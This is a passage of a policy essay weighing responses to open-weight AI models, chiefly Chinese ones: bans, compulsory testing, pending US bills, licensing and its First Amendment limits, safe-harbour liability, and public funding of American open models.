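A ban can work where the government already inspects what people use, as it does with defence contractors. It could also work fairly well against hosts of very large models. K3 needs at least 20 data-centre chips, so most small firms would lose access if American cloud companies dropped it. A ban would be harder to enforce on a model that fits on a gaming card, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. An American ban also wouldn't bind attackers abroad. In this autumn's attacks on South Korean banks, the attacker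 reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on government use could still serve the narrower aim of protecting agencies from hidden faults.

Compulsory testing has the widest support among people who reject a ban. Amodei admits that it would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* offers a way to begin without an agreement, by making access to the American market depend on passing the tests. That would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, since its licence is designed to earn money from large hosts. A developer with no American revenue to lose could ignore the requirement, and a model that failed would still be available on the internet after American hosts removed it.

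American bills would apply such duties mainly within the United States. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework (Office of Rep. Trahan, July 2026). It would also have officials define when a change to a model is "substantial", which is an urgent question for open-weight models because anyone can change them.

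Testing a foreign model is useful even when nobody can block its release. The British and American institutes published their results on K3's hacking ability on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could not have stopped the release, but they could have warned hospitals and software companies if the results had been alarming. Özcan and colleagues recommend investing in society's preparedness alongside safeguards, and such preparation works wherever a model comes from.

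Requiring licences would give a government more power over its own developers. Anthropic has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before they enter service. Requiring a licence to release weights might conflict with freedom of speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government loosened its restrictions before the court reached a new decision. Weights are a harder case than source code, because people cannot read them to learn how the program works.

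A licensing law could include the protections that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The agency would have to decide quickly and go to court to defend a refusal, and the court would have to rule promptly. These rules would limit abuse, but evidence about biological weapons is hard to present in open court, and a thorough test may take longer than a judge would allow.

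Licensing's greatest weakness is that a country can't apply it to models released abroad. If an American open-weight model is weaker than one from China, refusing to license it protects almost nobody. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules that penalise open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls an ability at all, or only decides who can use it easily. Refusing to license an American model would matter most if it were clearly the most capable model anyone was about to publish, which may be rare but is also when the stakes would be highest.

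Safe-harbour proposals rely on liability law rather than requiring developers to get permission before release. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have given a developer a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified its model. This would appeal to open-weight developers who worry about being sued over what strangers do with altered copies of their models. It would give little incentive to a company without American assets, which has little reason to fear an American court. The liability order that the White House considered in 2025 would have put pressure on hosts instead. A government could combine the two ideas by making hosts liable for breaches unless the model had passed an agreed set of tests. Foreign developers that wanted American hosts would then have a reason to submit their models for testing, but the rule would not reach people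 running private copies.

Public funding is the only proposal that would work better because weights cross borders, since foreign users could adopt the American models too. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the House committees ask for an American programme. A government could afford the compute. A final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole effort would cost about $1.4 billion. On the same assumptions, the total for a model trained with as much compute as Kimi K2.5 would be about $80 million. Salaries and data would add to both totals, and the programme would have to pay again for each new model to stay competitive.

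Government funding for American open models would give cautious users an alternative to Chinese ones, and the government could require filtered training data or a staged release in return. Funding would not remove dangerous models already in circulation. Rivals could also download the American weights and learn from them, a concern NTIA raised in 2024, although they would gain little from a model no better than the ones they already publish.
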